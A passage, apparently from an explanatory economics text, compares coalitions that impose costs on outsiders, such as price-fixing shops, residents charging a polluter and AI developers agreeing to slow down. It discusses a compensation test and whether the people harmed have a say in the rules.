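| Residents who charge a polluter | The polluter, and perhaps its customers | The polluter can negotiate, but its customers usually can't |
| Shops that fix prices | Buyers | No, and they may not know about the agreement |
| AI developers that agree to slow down | Customers who wait longer for better models | Only if a government represents them |
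| Homeowners who block new flats | People who would have lived there | Rarely, because they don't live there yet |

One test is whether the coalition's members would still gain if they had to compensate everyone who lost. The two shops fail because they gained £40 and would owe £80. Residents pass if keeping the pollution away is worth more to them than it costs the factory and its customers. But the same residents could fail if they used their joint power to demand too much. If a truck saves £10 by using a street and does £8 of harm there, a £12 fee would make it take the longer route, for a net loss of £2.

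An agreement can pass this test even if nobody receives compensation, so it also matters whether the people it harms have a say in the rules. Legislatures in many countries let workers bargain together through trade unions, although this can raise costs for employers and customers. Employers and customers can vote and campaign to change the rules, which buyers facing a secret cartel cannot do. An agreement between AI developers to slow down would be easier to defend if a government had publicly approved its terms, because companies could otherwise use safety as an excuse to keep out competitors.

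Giving everyone an advocate would help more outsiders be heard, but only if the coalition had to notify them and listen. People who might move into the new flats would still be missing from the negotiation, since nobody knows yet who they are.
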